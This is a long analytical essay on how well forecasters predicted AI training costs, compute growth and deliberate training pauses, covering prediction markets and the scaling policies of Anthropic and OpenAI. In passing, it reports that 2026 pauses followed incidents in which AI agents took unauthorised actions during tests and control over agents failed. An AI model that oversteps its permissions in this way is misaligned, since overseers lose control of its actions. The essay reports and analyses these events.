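Stanford University's AI Index, working with Epoch, estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, cost about $192 million to train and that Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, cost about $170 million. By those estimates, the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of about five and the experts' by a factor of about three. OpenAI may have finished a more expensive training run, for GPT-4.5, before the end of 2024, in which case both medians were even further off.

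These estimates depend on the costing method. The AI Index priced the chips as if the developer had rented them and put GPT-4 at $79 million, nearly twice Epoch's lowest figure of $43 million. If the same ratio held for Gemini Ultra, its estimated cost would fall to about $105 million, and both medians would still have been too low.

Metaculus ran a similar question on the cost of the most expensive training run and resolved it at $178 million for one date. The crowd's median forecast for that date appears to have been about $128 million, with a middle range of $60 million to $214 million. The median was also too low, but the result fell within the range. For later dates, the crowd's medians rise to $379 million, $873 million and about $1 billion.

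By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives no result for the compute-cost question but covers three tests of language models and the date when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On these four questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and AI experts had given 24.6%. The Olympiad result in July 2025 surprised both groups most. Superforecasters had given it a probability of 2.3%, and AI experts 8.6%.

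These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, so a general belief that technology moves slowly can't explain their low forecasts for AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

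The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical member's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, whereas the cost of training changes quickly.

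Superforecasters also forecast too low in an earlier contest, run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), those on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress on AI tests by more than any other group, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, meaning their probabilities best matched how often things happened. The contest covered test scores, not spending, but it suggests that skill at forecasting elections and wars does not carry over easily to AI.

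### How a trend model works

A trend model of training compute multiplies two quantities: how much a developer spends on a run, and how many operations each dollar buys. If spending starts at *S* and grows at a yearly rate *g*, and operations per dollar start at *E* and grow at a rate *h*, then training compute after *n* years is

*S* × *E* × (1 + *g*)ⁿ × (1 + *h*)ⁿ.

Suppose a training run costs $50 million and each dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the run uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4. If spending doubles every year and operations per dollar grow by 40% a year, compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 a year. Three years later, the developer spends $400 million on a run of about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 22 times the original. If spending grows by only 20% a year, compute grows by a factor of 1.68 a year, and the run three years later uses about 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a quarter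 as much as when spending doubles.

Chips improve fairly steadily, so forecasters disagree mostly about spending, which depends on what executives decide and what investors will fund. A model can get the compute right by accident if its modeller overestimates spending and underestimates how much chips will improve, so checking only the final number would miss both errors.

Some models add a third factor for better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. For the same run, a forecast of "effective compute" will be higher than a forecast of training compute, because training compute counts only the operations.

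### Cotra's and Epoch's spending assumptions

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report estimating when a developer could afford the compute to train an AI that would transform the economy. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out the report's spending assumptions beside the tournament's. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, which would require spending to double about every six months. She also gave a conservative figure of $300 million.

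For later years, Cotra worked backwards from what companies could pay. The largest technology companies held $50–100 billion or more in cash and were worth around $1 trillion each. She thought such a company might borrow 10–50% of its value for a project this important, raising another $100–500 billion. She estimated that a whole project would cost 2–10 times as much as the compute for its final run, because it would also include salaries, data and smaller experiments. From this she estimated that spending on a single run would reach $100 billion by 2040. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling roughly every two years. She capped long-run spending on a single run at 1% of the largest country's GDP, by comparison with the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

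| Forecast | Cost of the largest run | Growth in spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion by 2025 | about 41%, from 2025 to 2040 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million by end of 2024 | 6.4–11%, from 2024 to 2050 |
| Experts, 2022 | $60 million by end of 2024 | 5.7–19.5%, from 2024 to 2050 |
| Epoch's default, 2023 | $60 million in 2023 | 34–91% |

Cotra's early figures were too high. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. If the tournament teams were right that known runs cost about $10 million, neither happened, unless a company kept one secret. Her main figure for 2025 was about twice the $490 million or so that Epoch estimated it cost to train xAI's Grok 4, and her conservative figure was well below that estimate. The superforecasters were off by a factor of about five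 for a date only a year earlier.

In August 2022 Cotra slightly lowered a high forecast, writing that the fall in technology shares made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seem a little less likely. Some of the tournament teams, watching the same downturn that summer, took it as a reason to expect almost no growth. Forecasters who start from very different expectations can interpret the same news correctly and still end up more than an order of magnitude apart.

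Epoch's default growth rates turned out to be too low. At those rates, a run that cost $60 million in 2023 would cost $108–220 million in 2025, less than half of the $490 million estimated for Grok 4. The cost of the largest known run grew by about 125% a year, from Epoch's estimate of $43 million for GPT-4 in 2022 to Grok 4's $490 million in 2025. Hadshar noted that the default rates were much lower than the tripling per year that Ben Cottier, an Epoch researcher, had found across machine-learning systems between 2009 and 2022.

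Epoch also projected training compute directly, arguing in August 2024 that the largest runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 24 times as much as GPT-4. Whether this growth matches the trend depends on the dates used. It is almost exactly fourfold a year between the models' release dates, March 2023 and July 2025, but nearer to threefold if counted from when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, about seven months before its release.

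Between the same two runs, cost rose about elevenfold while operations per dollar only doubled, so most of the growth in compute came from spending. Anyone who assumed flat budgets would have missed nearly all of the increase. The split is rough, because Epoch may not have estimated the cost of both runs in the same way.

### Why the largest run can shrink while spending grows

A trend model can also overestimate compute. In September 2025 Epoch estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5, released that August, than for GPT-4.5, released in February. Each of OpenAI's previous main GPT models had used much more than the one before, so anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-5 to use the most yet.

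Epoch attributed the decline to OpenAI finding a better use for the money. GPT-4.5 relied mainly on a very large pre-training run. By 2025 developers were getting larger gains from reinforcement learning, which they could apply to a smaller model, and they did not yet know how to spend enormous sums on it effectively. A smaller model also costs less to run for hundreds of millions of users. Epoch expected the decline to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

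Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on compute was rising, and final training runwere only a small part of it. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models.

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on compute in one year: $500 million on its largest training run, $1 billion on experiments and $500 million on serving customers. The next year it spends $300 million on its largest run, $2.2 billion on experiments and $2.5 billion on serving customers. Its total spending has risen by 150%, but spending on its largest run has fallen by 40%. A forecaster who used the rise in hyperscalers' capex to predict the size of the largest run would have wrongly predicted an increase.

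The time a run takes also limits its size. If it lasts much longer than a few months, rivals' methods and chips improve while the developer is still training on old ones. A larger run therefore needs more chips working at once, and the developer may have to wait for a new data centre. One of the tournament's teams mentioned this limit in 2022 and suggested that developers might build systems out of several modules, so that total spending rose while each experiment stayed small. That mechanism was wrong for GPT-5, but the team was right that total spending could rise without a matching increase in the size of each experiment.

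Although OpenAI's largest training run did not grow in 2025, the industry's did, because xAI released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5. Changes in training methods are more likely to upset forecasts about a single company than forecasts about whichever company is in the lead.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Its compute supplement predicted that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, from the equivalent of about 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips to 100 million. This growth of 2.25x a year would come from more efficient chips (1.35x a year) and greater production (1.65x a year).

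At that rate the stock would have reached about 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch's count, published in January 2026, was a little over 15 million. The two figures may not cover the same chips, so a gap of this size is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

The scenario also described a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, which by late 2025 had data centres drawing 2 gigawatts and had trained its latest public model with 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that her company had ended 2025 with about 1.9 gigawatts, so the forecast of capacity was very close. The forecast of the largest training run was less accurate, at about twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, actual runs were about six months behind the scenario.

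The scenario's February 2026 self-assessment found that the measurable quantities in its 2025 predictions had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. That figure averages very different things, including coding test scores and company revenue, so it doesn't show how accurate the compute predictions were. OpenAI's annualised revenue, for example, was over $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's figure for its leading company.

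Despite a slower pace in 2025, the AI Futures Project stopped pushing its dates back. Its first quarterly update of 2026 moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project counts this milestone as reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The reasons for the change included new measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete, which can grow quickly in a year when the largest training run does not.

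## Forecasting platforms and betting markets on pauses in training

Trend models of compute can't predict a deliberate pause because they are based on the assumption that developers train whatever they can pay for. Forecasting sites and betting exchanges have hosted questions about pauses since 2023, and developers' actions began to provide some outcomes in the summer of 2026. The forecast probabilities had mostly been low, but how far off they were depends on how each question was worded.

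### The questions and their probabilities

The strictest wording is in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), which opened on 1 March 2024. It asked about a halt, announced before 2026, to every training run "above a certain size". The play-money betting site Manifold copied the question as *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* and summarised the criteria there. An announcement by any one of the three companies was enough if it cited safety reasons, however long the pause.

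In January 2025, 81 Metaculus forecasters gave a median probability of 4% and a mean of 6.7%, so a few of them must have given much higher probabilities than the rest. By the middle of the year, the median of 85 forecasters was 2.5%. In October it was 0.1%.

A probability like this should fall as the deadline approaches, even if forecasters' views of the companies don't change. If 4% was right for the whole of 2025 and a pause was equally likely at any time, the probability should have been about 2% at midyear and 0.9% in mid-October. The actual midyear forecast roughly matches, but the October forecast is far lower, so forecasters had apparently grown surer that no pause was coming. OpenAI announced its pause seven and a half months after the deadline, so the answer should be No, although the formal resolution is unconfirmed.

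Manifold's copy of the question stood at 12% in late 2024, with 57 traders. The two sites used identical criteria, but their probabilities, recorded within a few months of each other, differed by a factor of three. Manifold users also gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause research and development on AI capabilities before 2027.

An older Metaculus question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), asked whether each company would pause a model before 2025 specifically because it had detected dangerous capabilities. Fifty-two people made forecasts, and the question resolved No for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

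Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet real money, opened a much broader contract on 19 December 2024. It pays out if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI "pause any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 1 January 2027. The full terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* cover a pause on "any model" and "any other AI research". On 3 June 2026 the price implied a 10% chance, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). Another listing that month, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, showed 13%.

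Few people had traded Kalshi's market on a pause in AI research. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* preserves a page from February 2026 showing a total volume of $27,258, while ClearMarket counted $5,019 up to June. The larger figure may count each contract at its $1 face value, and the smaller one may count what buyers paid. Traders exchanged $4 in the 24 hours before ClearMarket's count.

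Polymarket, a blockchain-based betting market, offered the narrowest of these questions in October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) cites a 10 October post by Polymarket for the 40% figure. The post gives only the headline "Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month", and the detailed rules and the amount staked are unconfirmed.

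### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks after a safety incident in July. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian article relaying a Guardian report, reported that some of the largest planned runs were still on hold. The company would not say when the slowdown had begun or when normal work would resume. OpenAI later said it had restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

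The reports differed on what had stopped. The Insider described a two-week halt in testing models, whereas Heath described a pause in frontier training. If the exchange relied on a single news outlet to settle a bet on a pause in training, the choice of outlet could decide the outcome.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in its higher-risk environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. A forecaster who relied on that statement would have given a low probability to a pause.

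OpenAI began a second, wider pause on 20 September after another incident. It stopped training its most capable models and stopped its own staff and systems from using them (internal inference). ANI reported that training and internal inference resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

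During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said this model was not among those whose training it had paused, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Someone counting headlines could easily have mistaken the cancelled release for part of the pause.

The last event is Anthropic's delay of its next model's pre-training from November to January, which the company first disclosed in its October share filing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym calls the decision a pause in the title, but Amodei used the word "delayed".

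### The events tested against the wordings

All four events happened after the Metaculus question's deadline, so the table shows only whether each would have met the question's other conditions. The verdicts are plain readings of the wording, and an exchange's staff could reach different ones.

| Event in 2026 | Metaculus: a company announces a pause of all runs above some size | Kalshi: a company pauses any training or research for safety | Polymarket: Anthropic pauses training in October |
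|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Probably not: only some training stopped | Yes | No: wrong company |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | No: it chose what to stop by risk, not size | Yes | No: too early |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Probably: training of its most capable models stopped | Yes | No: wrong company |
| Anthropic, delay disclosed 26 October | Arguable: one large run, not yet started | Probably, if a delay is a pause | Unclear |

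The phrase "above a certain size" in the Metaculus column is hard to apply. A company that stops its largest run has stopped every run above a size just below that one. On that reading, OpenAI's hold on its largest planned runs in August might have been enough. But the question required the company to announce a pause of all such runs, and companies tend to describe their pauses by type of work or by model. OpenAI's September pause applied to its "most capable" models, which are probably among its largest, though a strict judge could object that capability is not the same as size.

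These criteria set no minimum duration, so an 11-day pause would count as much as a year-long one. If they required at least a month, the September pause would change from a probable Yes to a clear No. Anthropic's delay would meet that requirement, but it could still be too narrow to count because Anthropic continued its other training.

How the Metaculus question about dangerous capabilities resolves depends mostly on why a developer paused. OpenAI's August decision would probably count, because the company had found that its coming Astra model was nearing a critical threshold in cybersecurity and had suspended much of the work on it, according to The Insider. Anthropic's delay probably would not, since no incident prompted it.

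A loosely worded question can still exclude a company by accident. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* stood at 25% with three traders. A halt in training specific models or a delayed product would count, but only from a company with a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. OpenAI was privately held at the time of its pauses, so someone would have to decide whether its private valuation counts as market capitalisation. This problem no longer applied to Anthropic by 30 November, because its shares had begun trading on 19 November.

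Suppose that in June 2026 a forecaster saw a 50% chance that at least one of Kalshi's four companies would pause some work for safety reasons before the end of the year, a 10% chance that a company covered by the Metaculus question would stop all its largest runs in that time, and a 3% chance that Anthropic would pause any training in October. These estimates are compatible, but reporting just one of them as "the chance of a pause" could make her look alarmed or complacent.

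How Kalshi and Polymarket settled their contracts is unconfirmed. Kalshi's terms end the contract early once a qualifying event occurs. If its staff accepted OpenAI's August pause as such an event, people who had bought at 10 cents in June would have received $1 within about three months. Those buyers had a strong case for payment based on the contract's wording alone.

The Polymarket contract is harder to judge. Anthropic disclosed the delay in October, within the contract's window, but the run had not been due to start until November. The filing might have met the contract's rules if they counted an announcement, but not if they required a halt in training during the month.

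### Why a price can mislead

Traders are betting on how Kalshi will settle the question, so the price can be far below the chance of the event itself. If traders thought a safety pause was 30% likely, but that Kalshi would accept only one pause in three, they would pay only 10 cents. One trader complained on the Kalshi page in January 2026 that the question was "so weird" because companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety. Taken literally, that comment implies that the price should have been far above 10%. The price may have stayed low because traders expected a strict settlement, or because hardly anyone had read the terms.

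Traders had little reason to research the contract. If the $4 traded before 3 June bought Yes contracts at 10 cents each, it bought 40 of them, and the people holding No could gain at most $4 between them after waiting seven months. A share of that would not justify an hour of a professional's research into AI companies. Kalshi's terms set a level of $25,000 for one member's position, about five times the total ClearMarket had counted in the contract.

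The lack of money was specific to markets on training pauses. A single Polymarket contract on the timing of Anthropic's share sale had attracted $6 million by 28 October, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*, and another on its closing market value about $3 million. These prices deserve more trust because traders can profit more from correcting mistakes in them. However, more money does not guarantee accuracy or fix a badly worded contract.

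The wait for payment can also raise the price of a bet on an unlikely event. On 3 June a No contract cost about 90 cents and would pay $1 after 212 days if no pause occurred. At 4% interest, that $1 was worth 97.7 cents on 3 June, so even a trader who thought a pause impossible had no reason to push the Yes price below about 2 cents. When the contract opened, with two years to run, the equivalent Yes price was 7 or 8 cents. The wait therefore explains little of the 10% in June, though it could explain much of a similar price in December 2024. If the exchange pays interest on money tied up in bets, this effect mostly disappears.

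Vague terms give traders a different reason to stay away. In March 2026 Polymarket opened a market on when Anthropic would release its Claude Mythos model, and people bet nearly $3 million. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos* reported that on 9 June, shortly after Anthropic released a related model called Fable, the exchange added a rule that any model Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" would count. People who had bet on other dates were furious, because Fable was much more limited than the model described in the original leak. A release is usually easier to identify than a pause, so similar disputes over pause contracts seem likely.

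In Kalshi's summary, the New York Times verifies the outcome, but the full terms also list the companies' own releases. Longterm Wiki described the contract as effectively a bet on whether the newspaper would publish a certain kind of article. OpenAI's August pause was big news, so the choice of source probably did no harm in that case. It could matter for a pause that a company mentions only in a technical report, or for one that newspapers call a delay.

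The best-informed people are not supposed to trade. Kalshi bars employees of its source organisations, which include the four AI companies, and anyone else with material non-public information. Polymarket also prohibits trading on confidential information, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Publishes Enhanced Market Integrity Rules for US, DeFi Platforms*. These bans protect other traders but make the price less informative. Anthropic's managers knew about the pre-training delay before the public did, and if they obeyed the rules, the price did not reflect that knowledge.

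Some insiders break the rules. CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* reported that a White House teleprompter operator made over $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on President Trump's speeches. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such exchanges in the United States, had warned in September about contracts that depend on one person's conduct, which outsiders may be unable to verify. Contracts on training pauses raise much the same concern, because a few executives usually decide whether to pause. The Kalshi contract on a pause had only $5,000 in it, so insiders had little to gain by cheating, but a large and liquid market would tempt them more.

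### From 10% to 40%

Kalshi's 10% in June covered four companies over nearly seven months, whereas Polymarket's 40% in October covered one company over the last three weeks of a month, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Spreading the 10% evenly over the companies and days gives about 0.3% for one company in three weeks. On that rough conversion, the probability rose more than a hundredfold, though part of the rise could come from a difference in the markets' rules.

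Traders had good reason to raise their estimates sharply. In June, no major developer was known to have publicly halted frontier training for safety. By October, both OpenAI and Anthropic had done so despite competing with each other, and new incidents had shown that the causes were still present. A forecaster who stayed at 0.3% would have been ignoring the best available evidence.

The estimated chance of a pause depends on which past cases the forecaster counts. If pauses occur at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in a given period is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the number expected in that period. Anthropic had announced one pause in the ten weeks before 10 October. At that rate, *n* is 0.3 for the next three weeks, and the chance is 26%. Including OpenAI gives three pauses in twenty company-weeks, which raises *n* to 0.45 and the chance to 36%. But if the August pause was Anthropic's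 only one since January 2024, its rate was one in about 145 weeks, and the chance falls to 2%.

The traders' 40% is close to the estimates based on the recent weeks. Those estimates are probably too high as a base rate, because the ten-week window begins when the trouble began. The 2% is probably too low, since it gives a quiet month in 2024 as much weight as the month after an incident. The formula also treats the pauses as independent, which they were not. A company that has just repaired its systems may be less likely to pause again soon, and a company may be more willing to pause after a rival does. A forecast between 5% and 25% would have been easier to defend from this record than 40%, unless traders had other news about Anthropic's plans.

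One outcome cannot establish whether 40% was too high or 10% too low. Prices also don't record traders' reasons, so they cannot show whether traders in June were projecting their own priorities onto the companies. A trader who thought competition made a pause impossible could have accepted the same price as one who only expected the market to be settled strictly.

24/7 Wall St. treated the October price as a warning to investors, arguing that a training pause of any duration would hurt suppliers of chips, hardware and power first. The September quarter gives some evidence against this. It included Anthropic's August pause and nearly all of OpenAI's two pauses, yet the four largest spenders' capex still rose steeply. A developer that stops a run for 11 days must still pay for the computers it has rented, and can use many of them for other work. A pause long enough to make developers cancel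 orders could hurt suppliers, but the Polymarket headline did not specify a length.

Traders also had outdated information. By 10 October, OpenAI had been training its most capable models again for nine days, but it did not announce this for another two weeks. Anyone who thought OpenAI was still holding back had more reason to expect Anthropic to follow. Mowshowitz had publicly urged Anthropic to respond by delaying the release of its own top models, which he thought it could do because it was ahead. But a company can delay a release without stopping any training.

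## Company promises as forecasts of restraint

Traders had to guess what would make a developer stop, although Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a safety policy that works like a conditional forecast. Under these policies, the company will stop if a model reaches a stated capability and the company lacks the safeguards for it. The policies were a poor guide to what happened in 2026. In February, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, but it paused some training that summer anyway.

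### Taking a promise apart

A forecaster needs four things from a policy: the condition, the promised act, the exceptions and a way of checking. Suppose Northgate, the invented developer, publishes this promise: "If our model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, we won't release it until our security team approves the safeguards, unless a rival has already released a similar model." The condition is a capability. The promised act is a delayed release, so the promise doesn't help forecast pauses in training. The exception depends on what a rival has done. Outsiders can't check any of it, because Northgate's own staff run the tests and approve the safeguards.

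The forecaster can estimate the chance that this promise leads to a delay by multiplying several probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold. She might estimate a 40% chance that the model reaches the capability this year, a 25% chance that the safeguards are not ready, a 70% chance that no rival has released a similar model, and an 80% chance that Northgate keeps its promise and does not rewrite the policy. The result is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 6%, so the promise is unlikely to lead to a delay even though Northgate would probably keep it.

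It also makes more sense to judge such a promise by whether the safeguards were ready when the capability arrived. Counting delays is a bad way to judge it, because a company that wants to avoid having to stop has a good reason to finish its safeguards early, and if it does, the promise has worked without a delay.

### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

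Anthropic itself decided whether its safeguards were adequate, and it could change the definition of "adequate". On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third level, which no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it activated that level for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company called the change minor, and it may have been a sensible correction. But anyone forecasting a pause that month had to predict how Anthropic would define "adequate" as well as how good its security was.

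The condition was also becoming harder to judge. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others did. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened, so the decision was based on its own forecast of how rivals would behave.

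Critics replied that making a promise conditional on what others do changes it greatly, and that Anthropic should have published that condition at the start if it had always meant it. The company now says it made the earlier commitment regardless of whether other developers did the same. But a footnote in the October 2024 version allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, though few people treated this as central to the policy. In Anthropic's defence, a weaker promise is a better forecast if the company will keep it but would abandon a stronger one under pressure.

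Version 3.0 still contains two promises to delay, both dependent on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

| | Pledge of 2023 | Version 3.0, if Anthropic leads | Version 3.0, if rivals are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The next capability level is near and safeguards are not adequate | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk |
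| Promised act | Pause development and deployment | Delay both as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety | Delay both as needed until its safeguards match or exceed those of rivals |
| Way out | Redefine the level or the safeguards | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Evidence about one competitor is missing |

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final judgment on risk. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models pose similar dangers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. The policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their criticisms,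 but they cannot block a release.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. This clarification proved a better guide to its later decisions than the table. Forecasters who relied on the February rewrite would have lowered their estimate of the chance of a pause, but Anthropic halted some reinforcement learning in the summer and postponed its next model's pre-training in the autumn. Neither decision clearly follows from the policy's two promises. With leads as short as Amodei described, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up.

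The 2023 pledge may still have had some value. It covered dangers from a model's capabilities, whereas the summer halt followed unauthorised actions by AI agents during tests. Anthropic might have kept it in the situation it was written for, but there is no public case in which the company reached a threshold, admitted that its safeguards were inadequate and had to choose whether to honour the pledge.

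The new policy also includes goals with dates, which are easier to score. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company had "moderate confidence" of success, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October. Anthropic graded its own work, but it had named the comparison in advance. Still, delivering research early does not show that a company would give up revenue, and version 3.0 describes these goals as less than hard commitments.

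### How a rival clause works

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception for rivals to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

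Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it left the required level of assurance vague. The post also noted that OpenAI had not yet fully worked out its response to Critical, the highest threshold. The framework did promise that at that level OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. But OpenAI had not yet set that standard, so forecasters could not tell what would end the halt.

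A rival clause changes the kind of game the companies are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described, a company does better by pressing on whatever its rival does, so its beliefs about the rival make no difference. A company with a rival clause would prefer to hold back as long as others do too. Suppose holding back leaves Northgate 4 points better off than pressing on if its rival also holds back, and 6 points worse off if the rival presses on. If Northgate thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, it should hold back when

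4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 0.6.

If both companies have these preferences and each gives the other a 50% chance of holding back, both press on, although both would have preferred joint restraint. If credible news raised each estimate to 70%, both would hold back, even though their values and technology had not changed. The forecaster therefore has to estimate what Northgate believes about its rival, and that belief may be wrong. If Northgate's managers wrongly assume that the rival is as tempted to press on as they are, their mistake could start the race.

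The two real policies also treat missing information differently. OpenAI's favours restraint when the company is uncertain, because it keeps its requirements unless it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about competitors, so uncertainty favours going ahead, though it plans to maintain some protections regardless. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. On this point, OpenAI's clause is the stronger promise, despite the criticism it received.

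OpenAI's later conduct also suggests that a company may hold back without being sure that its rivals will. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI said its September 2026 pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI argued that without shared standards, a developer that slows down can't know whether others are doing the same. But it had just had a security incident, so it had reasons to pause that did not depend on its rivals. The pause is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if only a rival's safeguards were in doubt.

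### Models the companies held back

The record of AI developers' release decisions is longer than their record of pauses. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version, citing the risk of fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, reporting that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

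Some researchers thought at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. The company predicted that others would be able to reproduce the model, and two researchers from Brown University published their own copy in August. A desire for publicity could explain the nine-month delay, since calling a model too dangerous to release attracts attention, but so could real uncertainty about a new technology. No law prevented an earlier release, and the cost of running the model was too small to explain the delay. The most accurate forecast would have been that OpenAI would eventually release everything.

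In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Outsiders had already bet on a release date in the Polymarket contract that ended in a dispute when Anthropic released the more restricted Fable in June. Many of them had correctly expected a release but had not considered that Anthropic might split the model into a public version and a restricted one.

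Security is a good explanation for that split, because the split let Anthropic sell the model's ordinary abilities while keeping the dangerous ones from most customers. Cost is also plausible, since a developer short of chips has reason to limit the number of customers for its largest model, whatever it thinks of the risks. But if cost had been the only reason, Anthropic could have charged everyone a high price instead of choosing customers by what they did. Limiting access also brought publicity, but a general release would have done that too.

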